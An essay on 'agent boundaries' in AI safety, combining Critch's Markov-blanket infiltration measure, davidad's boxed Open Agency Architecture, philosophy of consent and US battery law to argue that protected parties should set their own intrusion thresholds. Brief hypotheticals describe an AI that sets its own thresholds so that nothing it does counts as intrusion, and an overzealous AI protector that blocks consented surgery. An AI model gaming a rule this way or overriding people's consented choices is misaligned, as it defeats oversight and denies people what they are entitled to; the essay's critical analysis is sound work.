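# Letting Each Agent Set the Standard for What Counts as Intrusion on It

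## What is an agent boundary, and why is it vague?

An agent boundary is whatever separates the inside of an agent from the rest of the world. An agent here is anything that takes in information and acts on it, including people, animals, companies and states. A person's skin, a cell membrane, the fence around a family's yard, the firewall around a computer network and a national border are all boundaries in this sense. These examples come from the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who defines a boundary as an "approximate causal separation of regions" in either physical space or an abstract space such as cyberspace (quoted in Lakin, 2023, *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*). This means that most of what happens outside can affect the inside only through the boundary, and vice versa.

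Laws against assault, trespass and eavesdropping protect boundaries, and so do ordinary manners. Each such rule involves a protected party, whose boundary the rule protects, and an actor, who might cross it. The actor can be a person, an institution or an AI system. Each rule also contains a boundary predicate, which is a word or test, such as "intrudes on" or "violates", that settles whether an act crosses the boundary. Words of this kind are vague. Standing close to a stranger on a packed train hardly intrudes on them, but standing just as close in an empty carriage does. Before anyone can apply the rule, someone has to set the standard, which is the threshold at which an act counts as crossing the boundary.

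### A safety rule built on boundaries

Lawyers have worked on this problem for centuries. AI safety researchers came to it recently, out of worry that a powerful AI system pursuing some goal will harm people along the way. One remedy would be to give the system a full account of what people value, but nobody has such an account. Critch and a few others proposed the less demanding requirement that AI systems respect the boundaries of people and other agents.

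Chris Lakin, who has written much of the introductory material on agent boundaries, argues for the idea in *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing "safety"* (2024). A bacterium survives only if its membrane holds, a nation stays sovereign only if nobody invades it, and a mind keeps its integrity only if it can resist manipulation. You can respect a bacterium's boundary without knowing what the bacterium wants, or whether it wants anything. Lakin presents intact boundaries as bare-minimum safety, because they keep you alive and in charge of yourself but don't guarantee that your life goes well.

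David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, has the most ambitious plans. In a dialogue with Lakin, *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), he says he wants to formalise injunctions against doing harm, against disrespecting autonomy and, most ambitiously, against excluding humans from cooperation. His Open Agency Architecture would keep very capable AI systems in a box and let out only plans that provably meet safety criteria, one of which is that the plan violates no human's boundary. Lakin put the British government's backing for the scheme at about £50 million over three years. *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality* (2023) describes another of his ideas, a "night watchman" AI that would guarantee its citizens a baseline of security and do nothing else.

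Such a rule leaves gaps, most of which its supporters admit. It would cover violence and pandemics but not cancer, which grows inside the boundary. It also would not forbid an AI system to destroy someone's food supply without touching the person. Davidad accepts this and would add a handful of positive goals, such as clean water and sustenance. A reader of Lakin's compilation raised a harder case, in which AI systems take over the whole economy, wait until people have forgotten how to run it, and then stop maintaining it. People would die even though the AI systems had crossed nobody's boundary. The boundary rule is therefore at best one part of safety. A machine must also be able to apply it, so its supporters turned to mathematics.

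### Markov blankets and infiltration

In statistics, a Markov blanket is a set of variables through which all influence between an inside and an outside must pass. Lakin (2023), in *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, explains it with a light shone in someone's eyes. The light affects the brain only through the signals the eyes send. If you already knew the exact state of the person's eyes, skin and other senses, learning about the light wouldn't help you predict what the brain will do next. Likewise, the person's thoughts affect the world only through speech and movement.

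Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, makes this exact. He splits the state of the world at each moment into four parts:

- V, the "viscera", meaning the inside of the agent;
- A, the active boundary, which the inside mainly controls (roughly, the agent's actions);
- P, the passive boundary, which the environment mainly controls (roughly, the agent's perceptions);
- E, the environment, meaning everything else.

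Information can then get in by the proper route, through P, or by some other route. Critch calls the second kind infiltration and measures it with conditional mutual information, the standard gauge of how much one thing reveals about another once you already know a third. For a single step in time,

infiltration = I( V<sub>next</sub>, A<sub>next</sub> ; E<sub>now</sub> | V<sub>now</sub>, A<sub>now</sub>, P<sub>now</sub> ).

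Infiltration measures how much better an observer who already knows the agent's current inside state, actions and perceptions could predict its next inside state and next action by also looking at the environment. If looking at the environment doesn't improve the prediction, infiltration is zero. Exfiltration measures information flowing the other way, from the inside to the environment, other than through the agent's actions, as would happen if someone could read the agent's mind. When both are zero, the boundary is perfect. To get one figure for a period of time, Critch combines the values from each step using an average, a discounted average or a maximum, and leaves the choice open.

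Having a blanket isn't enough to make something an agent, since even a rock has a fairly clear boundary, as *Understanding agency through Markov blankets* points out. Critch therefore adds that the inside and the boundary together must carry out a decision process that keeps the arrangement going. He describes this process with a decision rule that determines what the agent does next from its inside, actions and perceptions. The rule ignores the environment except as the agent perceives it, so it can describe the agent perfectly only if infiltration is zero. Infiltration is morally interesting because it measures how much the outside world determines what happens in you while bypassing your own way of deciding.

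It also lets Critch distinguish crossing a boundary from violating it. Two paramecia, which are single-celled organisms, sometimes open up to each other and exchange DNA. If each opens by its own decision rule, the DNA crosses both boundaries without violating either. A human example, from davidad, is a patient who consents to surgery.

Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, objected in *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* (2023) that Markov blankets do not fit anything that moves. He credits the argument to Sam Eisenstat, and Lakin's summary illustrates it with a grasshopper. Suppose the variables in a model of the world are the physical properties of small regions of space and time. A Markov blanket in that model is a fixed set of regions. The grasshopper may hop left or right depending on what it senses, and the model has to allow for both. A blanket around both paths includes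 a good deal of empty air, while a blanket around only the regions where the grasshopper is certain to be no longer contains it after the first hop. The blanket can't be chosen after seeing which way the grasshopper goes, because it is a property of the model before anyone learns the outcome. One could start from a model that already has a variable labelled "grasshopper", but then the blanket is no longer needed to find the grasshopper.

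John Wentworth replied that this takes too narrow a view of Markov blankets, because the variables need not be fixed places. "The temperature at the surface of the skin" is a valid variable wherever the skin happens to be. Demski accepted the point and added a note to his post that the argument had unnecessarily assumed that the blanket must fit neatly onto a causal model. Part of the worry remains, because Critch needs cause and effect to tell inputs from outputs, and a blanket built from variables without fixed locations does not automatically provide them. Finding the boundary in practice also remains unsolved. Zarncke's overview of August 2026, *The open problems of the AI alignment field and their cruxes*, still lists the line between agent and environment as an open problem, though as something researchers might learn to measure.

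### Why a measure is not yet a rule

Even if an AI system could locate every person's boundary and compute the infiltration across it, those measurements would not determine what the system should refrain from doing. Lakin's *Formalizing «Boundaries»* defines a violation as infiltration across a human's Markov blanket, but acknowledges that real blankets always leak. Airborne viruses get in, and brain waves radiate out. If any infiltration above zero were a violation, everyone would constantly be violating everyone else's boundaries. The rule therefore needs a threshold above zero, which the formula does not contain.

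A reader commenting on the dialogue between Lakin and davidad asked how much of a toxin one person may feed another before violating a boundary. The carbon dioxide in a person's breath reaches the people nearby, and alcohol in a pudding affects whoever eats it, a little or a lot depending on the amount. The reader doubted that any single heuristic would cover such cases, and added that culture and local law already set some boundaries, such as property boundaries.

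More precise measurement would not settle it, because bits of information are a poor guide to what matters. Suppose the only uncertainty about a room is whether a lethal gamma-ray source in the wall has lost its shielding, and the chances are even. Infiltration from that source is at most one bit in a single step, the information in one coin toss. A harmless background field that is equally likely to be in any of 1,024 states, each leaving its own faint trace in the body, would contribute ten bits. The result also depends on whether we average the steps or take their maximum, since one stab wound barely changes a lifetime average but counts in full toward a maximum.

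Advice poses the opposite problem. It enters through the ears, which are a proper channel, so it need not involve any infiltration, yet people can manipulate one another with words alone. In the discussion under Lakin's 2024 post, davidad tried to handle such cases with a different test. It uses a simplified model of a person in which influence flows only through the usual channels, and an actor pierces the person's boundary by making that model worse at predicting what happens. By this test, ordinary speech doesn't pierce a boundary even when it distracts the listener, but a sound loud enough to do damage does. Enclosing someone's house in concrete with the person inside probably does too, because the model assumes that people can walk to nearby streets, though pouring more concrete around someone already imprisoned would not. He marked advertising "maybe" and called it "a weak point" of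 the concept.

The test is an improvement, but its answers depend on a picture of typical human life. What is typical differs between a monastery and a nightclub, so someone has to choose the picture. Another participant considered a cell that lets in both a virus and food, and could see no way to call only the virus's entry a violation without referring to what the cell prefers.

### "Tall", "intrusive" and the missing number

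Many ordinary words have the same gap in their meaning. Égré (2026), in *Vagueness*, suggests that "tall" means "whose height exceeds t", where t is a threshold that the meaning of the word leaves open. Measuring a man's height does not settle t, so there are borderline cases, such as a man of 180 centimetres, where whether he is tall has no absolute answer. Égré models t as a bell curve centred on 180 centimetres with a standard deviation of 5. The chance that a man counts as tall then rises smoothly with his height. It is about 16 per cent at 175 centimetres and about 84 per cent at 185.

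The lack of a step gives rise to an ancient puzzle, the sorites paradox, or paradox of the heap. A man of two metres is tall, and a man one millimetre shorter than a tall man seems to be tall too. But applying that reasoning 500 times leads to the conclusion that a man of one and a half metres is tall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) surveys the proposed solutions. Some philosophers hold that there is a sharp line between tall and not tall but that nobody can know where it lies. Most think the meaning of the word is unsettled in the middle. The dispute makes little difference to someone who has to follow a rule, because they can't find a line in either case.

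Context-dependence is separate from vagueness. A height of 1.8 metres is tall in one population and unremarkable in another, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on vagueness notes. *Notes to Sorites Paradox* (Hyde and Raffman, 2018) lists other things that can make up a context besides the comparison class, including purposes, speakers' interests and standards of application. Fixing the context narrows the range for t but doesn't reduce it to a single value. Even among professional basketball players, no particular millimetre makes a man tall. Judgements also vary with the person making them. Égré reports that people's own height partly influences whom they call tall, and that a sixteen-year-old and a fifty-year-old differ over who is old.

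"Intrudes on" has all these features, and it also involves more than one scale. A noise can be loud or long, come at noon or at three in the morning, and come from a friend or a stranger. A standard has to specify which of these count and how to weigh them against each other before it can set a limit. People can leave "tall" open in conversation without losing anything, but an actor deciding whether to go ahead has to settle what "intrudes on" covers, because the act will either happen or not.

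So the threshold has to come from somewhere. Take a trumpet player in a block of flats and the neighbour on the other side of the wall. There are four obvious candidates to set the standard:

- The actor could set it. The trumpeter then judges how much practice is too much for the neighbour.
- The community could set it, by custom or by law, as when a building has quiet hours. A participant in the discussion under Lakin's post gave the example of an airhorn: society agrees to blame whoever blows one in your ear.
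- A neutral judge could set it. Somebody with no stake in the noise listens to both sides and decides, perhaps by asking what a reasonable person would put up with.
- The protected party could set it. The neighbour says how much trumpet is too much for the neighbour.

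## What does the proposal say, and what supports it?

The own-standard rule gives the decision to the neighbour. The trumpeter, the other residents and any judge they call in then have to work with the neighbour's answer. In symbols:

act a intrudes on party p if and only if m(a, p) > t<sub>p</sub>

Here m(a, p) is the size of the act's effect on the party, and t<sub>p</sub> is a threshold that the party sets. Everyone can use the same scale m, and only t changes from one party to the next.

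The party's power is limited because it sets a threshold only for effects on itself. The neighbour can't declare that a trumpet in another town intrudes on him when none of the sound reaches him, and he can't set the threshold for the family upstairs. An action can also intrude on someone without wronging them, because whether the actor had a good enough reason is a separate question. A firefighter who breaks down a door probably intrudes on the people inside by any standard they would have set, but most of them will be glad of it.

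A single threshold per party is rarely enough. In *Benign Boundary Violations*, an essay on friendship and personal limits, Duncan Sabien (2022) points out that someone may welcome touch from a spouse and close friends but not from strangers, and on the shoulder but not on the thigh. So t has to vary with the actor and the kind of act. Some parties will also want to adjust the scale. Suppose the neighbour counts each minute of trumpet after ten at night as three minutes, and sets his threshold at 60. An hour at noon scores 60 and does not intrude, but twenty-five minutes at eleven at night scores 75 and does intrude. The more of the scale a party sets, the less an outsider can predict whether an act intrudes by measuring the act alone.

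The rule also leaves some vagueness in place. Sabien describes a grey area, sometimes wide, in which people are unsure how they feel about an act. The neighbour may not know whether his limit is 60 or 70, and the rule settles only who gets to pick a number in that range.

### Fixing the judge

A theory about the word "fun" helps show what kind of rule this is. John and Mary are riding a roller coaster. John says it is fun, and Mary says it isn't. They clearly disagree, yet neither seems to be mistaken. The linguist Peter Lasersohn (2005) tried to explain how this is possible in *Context Dependence, Disagreement, and Predicates of Personal Taste*.

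The obvious explanations of what "fun" means fail. If it meant "fun for me", John and Mary would not be disagreeing, just as two people don't disagree when one says "I'm a doctor" and the other says "I'm not a doctor". If it meant "fun for most people", John could refute Mary with a survey, and a man happily cataloguing his paper clips would have to admit that it was not fun, even though he was having fun.

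Lasersohn keeps the meaning of the sentence the same for everyone and lets its truth depend on an extra parameter, which he calls the judge. The content of a sentence becomes a function that takes an individual, a time and a possible world, and returns true or false. A context supplies a judge, a time and a world, and the sentence is true in that context if its content is true for those three. "The roller coaster is fun" can therefore be true with John as judge and false with Mary as judge. If John says the ride is fun and Mary says it is not, they still contradict each other, because the two sentences are never both true for the same judge.

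People normally take themselves as the judge, but not always. Lasersohn imagines a mother asking how two-year-old Bill liked the rides at an amusement park. The father answers that the merry-go-round was fun but the water slide was rather too frightening. What he says about the merry-go-round is true if it was fun for Bill, whatever the father thought of it. People can also take no one as the judge, but then the sentence has no truth value.

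Letting speakers choose the judge for "intrusive" would be useless, because the trumpeter and the neighbour could each choose himself and both would be right. The own-standard rule makes the protected party the judge, no matter who is speaking. Everyone then has to talk about intrusions on the neighbour the way the father talked about Bill's rides. Lasersohn considers making the speaker the judge in every case, and notices that this would remove the relativity and make speakers objectively right or wrong. Fixing the protected party as judge has the same effect. Once the neighbour has a threshold, there is one answer to whether the trumpet intrudes on him, and a trumpeter who disagrees with it is mistaken.

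The theory of judges can't show that anyone ought to adopt the rule, though. Lasersohn deliberately leaves ethics aside, and nobody has a duty just because roller coasters are no fun for Mary. The proposal needs a separate argument for why Mary's threshold should bind John.

### One contact, three people

The rule also comes in several versions, and the arguments for it support some better than others. For example, a colleague's hand on the upper arm might score 4 on a scale from 0 to 10. Mira's threshold is 2, Tom's is 5 and Joan's is 8. The common standard in their office is 5.

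The contact intrudes on nobody by the common standard, since 4 is less than 5, but it intrudes on Mira by the own-standard rule. This is called extension, because Mira counts as intrusion something that the common standard permits. If the score rises to 6, perhaps for an arm around the shoulders, the contact intrudes on all three by the common standard but only on Mira and Tom by the own-standard rule, because Joan has waived the office's protection.

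Some people will accept waiver but not extension. In their version, each party's threshold is the higher of its own and the common one. Mira's becomes 5, Tom's stays at 5 and Joan's stays at 8. The contact of 4 then intrudes on nobody, and the contact of 6 still intrudes on Mira and Tom.

A person's word might be what makes an act an intrusion, in which case she cannot be wrong about it, or it might be evidence of a threshold that exists anyway, in which case she could be mistaken or lying, and her flinching would also count as evidence. Suppose an actor estimates each threshold as a weighted average of the one the person states and the office norm, with a weight w between 0 and 1 on her statement. Joan's estimated threshold is 5 + 3w and Mira's is 5 − 3w. Joan's waiver then covers the contact of 6 only if w is at least a third, and Mira's objection to the contact of 4 succeeds only if w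 is more than a third.

A rule could also use idealised thresholds, the ones agents would settle on if they knew the facts. Perhaps Mira avoids touch because she wrongly believes it spreads an illness she fears, and Joan tolerates a great deal because she thinks everyone in her trade has to. If both would then settle on 5, this rule gives the same verdicts as the office norm.

The last choice is whether to require notice, since colleagues can't see that Mira's threshold is 2. Without a notice requirement, a colleague intrudes on Mira the first time they put a hand on her arm, though few would blame them. With one, the default of 5 applies until the colleague knows her standard or has had a fair chance to learn it. The requirement has an odder effect on Joan, because a colleague who puts an arm around her without knowing her views has intruded on her even though she doesn't mind.

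Philosophers disagree on the same point about consent. *Defective Normative Powers* (2022) describes what it calls the mental state view, on which you consent as soon as you form the right attitude, and telling the other person only informs them of a permission that already exists. Others think consent requires some outward behaviour. Ruth Chang observes in *Do We Have Normative Powers?* (2020) that promising and consenting seem to need communication, whereas someone dying alone in hospital can privately forgive an old enemy.

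| Version | A contact of 4 intrudes on | A contact of 6 intrudes on |
|---|---|---|
| Common standard | nobody | Mira, Tom, Joan |
| Own standard, waiver and extension | Mira | Mira, Tom |
| Own standard, waiver only | nobody | Mira, Tom |
| Own standard, party's word as evidence with a weight below a third | nobody | Mira, Tom, Joan |
| Own standard, idealised (Mira and Joan both move to 5) | nobody | Mira, Tom, Joan |
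| Own standard, notice required and nobody has spoken | nobody | Mira, Tom, Joan |

With these numbers, any one of three modest-sounding qualifications is enough to turn the own-standard rule back into the common standard: treating the party's word as evidence, correcting it for false beliefs, or requiring notice. Other numbers would give milder results, but saying that you support the rule tells people little unless you also say which version you mean.

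### Surgeons and boundary protocols

At least the need for waiver has come up in AI safety. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, davidad describes a patient who consents to a surgeon cutting into her to remove a tumour. An AI system that protected people's skin regardless of consent would stop the surgeon, and the patient could do nothing about it.

Davidad's remedy would be what he calls boundary protocols, an idea he credits to Critch. Lakin roughly summarizes the idea as saying that if you find and follow the right protocol for dealing with another agent's boundary, all cooperation with that agent will be safe. Davidad thinks boundary protocols would be strictly better than his current approach, which uses only boundaries, but he does not see how to fill in the mathematics.

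Waiver would supply part of what he is looking for. If an incision scores 10, the patient raises her threshold to 10, but only for this surgeon to remove this tumour this morning. If the surgeon also takes out her healthy appendix, he has intruded on her. So a usable protocol has to record who may do what, and for what purpose. The example doesn't support extension, since nobody needs a stricter threshold than usual to have an operation.

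Evan Miyazono, who founded the AI safety organisation Atlas Computing and raised the question about toxins, discussed this in a comment on the dialogue. He accepts that some boundaries, such as the one in the surgery case, have a single intuitive answer. He says others, such as property rights and the sovereignty of towns, have several possible answers, and someone must choose one "via subjective preference". He also asks when a fetus gets its own boundary, and whether euthanasia always violates a boundary if the body's boundary is there to keep metabolism going.

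Miyazono sees practical advantages in admitting this. Boundaries remain usable where more than one definition would work, and developers could build AI systems to match the boundaries the law already protects instead of deriving new ones. He guesses that boundaries defined without preferences may be enough for preserving life.

His comment supports the claim that someone's preference must help decide what counts as intrusion, but it takes further argument to show that the preference must be the protected party's. Property and municipal borders depend on law and custom, which are the preferences of a community, but with euthanasia, the person whose life it is has an obvious claim to be the one whose preference counts.

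### The party knows its own case

One argument is that each agent knows its own situation best. The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill held that even the most ordinary person knows his own feelings and circumstances far better than others can. Society has to rely on general presumptions, which may be false, and outsiders are liable to misapply even the true ones.

Lasersohn gives a reason to think this advantage is unusually strong in matters of taste. Someone who sees a red car could be wrong about its colour because they might be colour-blind, but someone with an unusual tongue who tries the chili and likes it is still justified in calling it tasty. If intrusion is like taste, nobody can correct Mira about how a hand on her arm feels.

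The common standard fits few people well. Sabien suggests that social convention sets the limit at roughly the personal boundary of someone at the 90th percentile of sensitivity, though he allows that the true figure varies and might be 70 or 95. In a firm of 200 people, normal behaviour would already be too much for 20, while most of the other 180 would be happy with more than the rules allow. Sabien himself enjoys it when his fiancé checks for his phone and then pushes him into a swimming pool fully clothed. He would not want a new colleague to try this with a stranger, and he insists that only the recipient can say whether such an act was benign.

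I would trust this argument for feelings, but not much beyond them. Lasersohn contrasts "the chili is tasty" with "the chili contains pork", a matter of fact that the eater can easily get wrong. Many intrusions have a factual part of this kind. For example, you know whether a pill tastes bitter, but you may not know what it is doing to your liver.

Also, a party can know best without having the final say, because other evidence can outweigh even excellent testimony. So the argument supports treating the party's word as strong evidence, but does not show that her word makes an act an intrusion.

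Mill also did not want each person to set the terms for everyone else. When a temperance campaigner of his time complained that the sale of alcohol invaded his "social rights", Mill thought the claim monstrous, because it would let every claimant decide by his own standard how other people must live. Mill's principle protects Joan when she accepts more than the office norm allows, but it does much less for Mira, because her standard restricts what her colleagues may do.

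### Consent as a power

Another argument begins from consent. According to *Consent and Normativity*, almost all philosophers and ordinary people accept that valid consent can make an impermissible act permissible. That makes consent a normative power, which Chang describes as a capacity to create reasons by willing something or saying so. She contrasts such powers with the ordinary ways in which reasons arise. For example, a boulder that falls onto the road gives you a reason to swerve, and punching someone in the nose gives you a reason to make amends.

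A hairdresser who gives a sleeping customer exactly the haircut she would have chosen still wrongs her, because the decision was hers. Her self-knowledge can't explain the wrong, since he judged her taste correctly. The philosopher David Owens holds that we have an interest in being able to settle by our own declaration whether an act wrongs us, regardless of whether it harms us. Healey (2016), in *The Power of Consent*, likewise traces the force of consent to the interests of agents. If that is right, a party's say over its boundary doesn't depend on its being well informed, and people may consent on a whim or refuse a kindness.

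The party need not put its standard into words, either. According to *Joseph Raz's criticisms of Simmons' definition of consent*, the legal philosopher Raz thought that any behaviour could give consent if the person believed it would change another's rights or duties in the right way. His example is a visitor who enters a park after reading a notice that everyone who enters must obey the rules. The visitor only wants a pleasant walk but has still agreed to the rules. Most people probably set their thresholds this way, through what they knowingly take part in.

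One reason to believe that we have such powers comes from Raz, who argued that promises bind because it is desirable for people to be able to bind themselves. Murphy (2025), in *If You Do Have the Power to Promise*, finds this extraordinary and undefended. A legislature can create a power because it would be a good one to have, but morality, he argues, has no legislature, and a power's desirability doesn't show that anyone has it. On his view, a dean has the power to suspend students if the student conduct rules grant it, even if it would be better for a faculty committee to have it.

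I don't think Murphy's objection weakens the own-standard rule much, because the rule is a proposal for what to put into laws, codes of conduct and the specifications of AI systems. If the people who write these decide that Mira's word fixes the threshold, then under those rules it does, and the desirability of giving her that power is the sort of reason they should consider. The objection applies only to someone who claims that Mira already has this power before any law or custom grants it.

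Extension is harder to justify in this way than waiver. Joan releases her colleagues from a duty when she consents, whereas Mira puts them under a stricter one when she sets her threshold at 2. Raz called a power to impose duties on others "authority", and people are much warier of it than of a power to waive duties. Murphy notes that many philosophers find absurd the idea that even parents have natural authority of this kind over their children.

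A defender of extension can reply that the duty is not new. Everyone already had a duty not to intrude on Mira, and she has only filled in the detail, as a dinner guest does when he mentions a nut allergy. The cook's duty not to poison his guests now rules out the walnut cake. But the guest's word matters because it is evidence of an allergy, and if he made the allergy up, the cake was never dangerous to him. For Mira's word to create the intrusion, the touch would have to count as an intrusion even if it didn't bother her. So the allergy comparison supports only the version of extension that treats the party's word as evidence.

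One could also doubt whether Mira has used a normative power, since her dislike of touch is just a fact about her and she can have it without ever having willed anything. If the case for the rule rests on normative powers, then "a threshold that p sets" has to be taken literally, and Mira must do something to set it. A notice requirement is then much more natural than it would be if the threshold were simply a feature of her psychology.

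### The actor can't define its way out

The simplest argument for the proposal is that the actor must not set the standard. Suppose that the most intrusive thing the trumpeter wants to do to his neighbour scores 70. If he chooses the threshold, he can set it at 70, and then nothing he wants to do counts as an intrusion. He could sincerely promise never to intrude and carry on as before. An AI system that pursued some goal and set its own thresholds could do the same without breaking any rule.

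Actors can also err in the other direction. Davidad's overzealous protector has no selfish motive, but it sets the threshold so low that the patient cannot have surgery.

This argument works, but it isn't enough to establish the own-standard rule. It rules out letting the trumpeter set the standard, but not the building's residents or the neutral judge. It also counts somewhat against the neighbour, who has interests too and might call every note an intrusion. Conflicting and inflated claims are a separate problem.

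There is some case for letting the community in particular set the standard. Lovett, a philosopher who writes on the moral force of social norms, compares families in China and England. Older relatives in China commonly press adult children about their relationships, while in England they mostly stay out of it. Lovett doubts that either group is acting wrongly, because the two countries' norms differ. If Lovett is right, how much advice counts as meddling depends at least partly on where you live.

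The own-standard rule can accommodate most of this by treating the local norm as the default. An English woman who likes her aunts' opinions can ask for them. A Chinese man who tells his relatives to stop giving theirs is the difficult case. Lovett's comparison suggests that the relatives did nothing wrong before he spoke, but it doesn't settle what they owe him afterwards, and the own-standard rule and the common standard differ on that.

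Taking control of the threshold, t, away from the actor isn't enough. If the trumpeter measures his own act, he can record a 70 as a 40 and leave the neighbour's threshold alone. He can also influence the neighbour until the threshold goes up. The reason for denying him control over t applies equally to the measurement, m, and to any means he has of influencing t.

### Critch's objection: preferences come back in

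The own-standard rule fits poorly with the purpose of the boundaries programme. *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* quotes Critch as aiming "to treat boundaries as more fundamental than preferences". His reason is that outsiders can often observe a boundary by measuring how much information crosses it, whereas they can only infer preferences from behaviour. This approach was attractive because an AI system could respect people without first working out what they want. If the system must learn each person's threshold for intrusion, it seems to face that same task again.

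The reply is that preferences were never entirely absent. The measure of infiltration had no threshold, and telling a virus from food already seemed to require asking what the cell prefers. Critch's own account of the paramecia depends on each organism opening up according to its own decision rule. A decision rule isn't quite a preference, but it is hard to see what else besides preferences would serve as the decision rule in a human being.

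The rule also requires much less than a full account of what people value. An AI system would need to know how much of certain things Mira will put up with, but not whether she prefers jazz to opera or how she ranks health against wealth. The boundary is still needed to determine whose preference matters for a given act. When there is noise in the neighbour's flat, his wishes count rather than those of his cousin in another city.

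This is still a real retreat from Critch's aim, because thresholds that vary by actor, purpose and time of day add up to a long list. A bacterium also can't set a threshold, though Lakin's account could protect it without knowing its wishes. I think the retreat is worth making for people, and that the original idea is still attractive as a default for things that have boundaries but no opinions about them.

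### People who undervalue themselves

A party can also set its threshold too high. The philosopher Thomas Hill described a wife who defers to her husband in everything. She wears what he likes, invites the guests he wants and moves house for his job, because she believes serving her family is a woman's proper role. Hill called this servility, a failure to understand or value one's own moral rights. If her threshold for anything her husband does is 9, he will hardly ever count as intruding on her under the own-standard rule.

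Allowing extension but not waiver would set the threshold at whichever is lower, the party's own or the common one, so nobody could give up the common protection. But it would also lower Joan's threshold from 8 to 5 against her wishes and require the surgeon to stop operating, which very few people want.

A better answer is that you can waive a right only if you know you have it, so failing to complain is not enough. A wife who agrees knowing that she may refuse has waived her right, but the default should still protect a wife who has never thought of refusal as open to her. This answer gives the right result in many cases without overruling anyone who understands her position. It is much less secure when oppression has shaped what she wants as well as what she knows.

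The rule's defenders can also point out that the husband may be mistreating his wife without intruding on her, by exploiting her or showing her too little respect. A commenter under the compilation agrees that consent removes the problem in surgery but says that in many other cases it does not cancel the violation. The commenter gives no test for telling these cases apart, and any such test would limit the own-standard rule from outside.

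### Who does the correcting?

Most people who worry about servility, or about Mira's false belief, want to use the threshold the agent would set if she were informed, rational and free from pressure. Even Sabien, who leaves the verdict to the recipient, defines a personal boundary as the line people would draw if they had perfect access to their own minds. He counts an act as benign only if the recipient says so without pressure and keeps saying so over time.

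Nobody can observe what Mira would want under ideal conditions, so somebody has to work it out by deciding which facts she would need, what "rational" means, and which influences count as pressure. Whoever does this controls her threshold. If the actor does it, the actor regains the power that the rule took away. A colleague who thinks Mira is irrational about touch could put a hand on her arm while she objects, and claim to be following Mira's own standard.

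In a footnote, Lasersohn considers replacing the judge with a system of criteria. "Wine is tasty, even though no one likes it" could then be true, because wine might meet the criteria even if every actual drinker dislikes it. An idealised threshold could likewise make a contact count as an intrusion on Joan, or not, when Joan herself would never agree.

A commenter on *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* raises a related worry about coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal to build an AI system that does what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought things through. The commenter argues that the many ways to define a group's wishes lead to completely different results, and that a system acting on one definition has no way to discover that it is a bad one. The commenter also objects that a person harmed by the resulting wishes has had no meaningful influence over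 them, and would instead give each person meaningful influence over which preferences concerning her are adopted. This argument is about pooling a whole population's wishes, which adds its own difficulties, but a single person also has many possible idealised selves and doesn't get to choose between them.

Giving up idealisation altogether seems too drastic. Mill allowed that you may seize a man who is about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. Where there is only a risk, Mill thought you should warn him and let him decide. The same approach works for thresholds. Mira's colleague may tell her that touch doesn't spread the illness and ask her again, but may not answer for her. If she now says 5, the threshold is 5, and if she still says 2, it stays at 2. This keeps most of the benefit of idealisation and leaves the decision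 with her, but it works only for a party who can understand the information and reply.

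## Who decides what counts as offensive or unconsented contact?

If Mira sued the colleague who put a hand on her arm, her claim would be for battery, the civil wrong of intentionally making harmful or offensive contact with someone who hasn't consented to it. The hand did her no physical harm, so an American court would have to decide whether she consented and whether the contact was offensive. Consent depends on what Mira was willing to permit, whatever her reasons. Offensiveness depends on a reasonable sense of personal dignity, which a jury usually judges by the social norms of the day.

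For everyday contact, then, people can waive the law's protection but not extend it. If Joan is happy for a colleague to put an arm around her, the colleague commits no battery, even if others in the office disapprove. Mira will probably lose her case. The ALI Adviser, a website about the work of the American Law Institute, describes a case in which a federal appeals court found nothing offensive in touching a colleague's shoulder to get his attention.

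The American Law Institute is a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. It publishes Restatements, which set out American common law as a series of rules. Courts often follow them but don't have to. The institute's *Battery*, a draft section from 2015, describes several plaintiffs like Mira. One was a paralegal in North Dakota who sued a man for pushing him out of an office with the door. The paralegal said that his religious beliefs made him very sensitive to evil spirits and that the incident had left him trembling, but the court ruled against him. Another plaintiff had just given her supervisor some Christmas cookies when he hugged her. The court in her case held that the hug was not offensive even if she hadn't consented to it.

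Some lawyers would drop the separate test of offensiveness. The torts scholar Dan Dobbs argued that any contact should count as offensive if the person touched neither consented nor appeared to. Utah's highest court has written that offensive contact includes any contact a person expressly says is unwanted. On that view, Mira would only have to tell her colleagues not to touch her for their touch to count as offensive. William Prosser, who wrote the best-known American treatise on torts, doubted that anyone could "erect a glass cage around himself" and make everybody else pay for touching it.

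Yet in surgery and sexual contact, the law already lets people build something like Prosser's cage, because courts treat any touching without consent as offensive. A Jehovah's Witness can refuse a blood transfusion that most patients would accept. Someone who won't kiss a partner before marriage has a claim if the partner kisses them anyway. In both areas, the protected person decides which contact is allowed and which is offensive. The institute spent several years debating whether the same should hold elsewhere, at least when the actor knows what the other person can't bear.

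### The known-sensitivity rule

The first two Restatements expressly took no position on contact that the actor knows will offend someone's "abnormally acute sense of personal dignity". Section 103 of the 2015 draft kept the test of reasonable dignity in part (a), but part (b) added liability for contact that is highly offensive to a person's unusually sensitive sense of dignity, if the actor knows this. Three illustrations show how part (b) would work.

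- Rachel tells her surgeon, before a Caesarean, that her moral and religious beliefs forbid any man but her husband to touch her unclothed. The surgeon promises to respect this and informs the nursing staff in writing. Daniel, a nurse who thinks the preference foolish, assists at the operation and touches her.
- Bella knows that her coworker Donna is terrified of butterflies, and puts a harmless one on her neck as a joke.
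- A caterer knows that Omar, a wedding guest, refuses pork on religious grounds. He forgets to tell the kitchen, realises his mistake as the food is going out, and keeps quiet to save himself the trouble of another meal.

Daniel, Bella and the caterer would all be liable. Rachel's story comes from an Illinois case, *Cohen v. Smith* (1995), though the judges did not expressly adopt a rule about known sensitivities.

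The reporters, the scholars who write the institute's drafts, began with medicine. A doctor needs consent even for a treatment that will greatly help the patient, and patients may refuse for reasons few people share. The reporters found this hard to reconcile with requiring Rachel to prove that her sense of dignity was reasonable. They also argued that an actor who knows the contact will be highly offensive knows that the other person doesn't consent, and ordinarily has no legitimate interest in going ahead. Finally, the rule would fit related torts. Someone who makes you expect a blow can be liable for assault even if a reasonable person would not have expected one, and exploiting a known vulnerability already counts against the defendant in claims for emotional distress.

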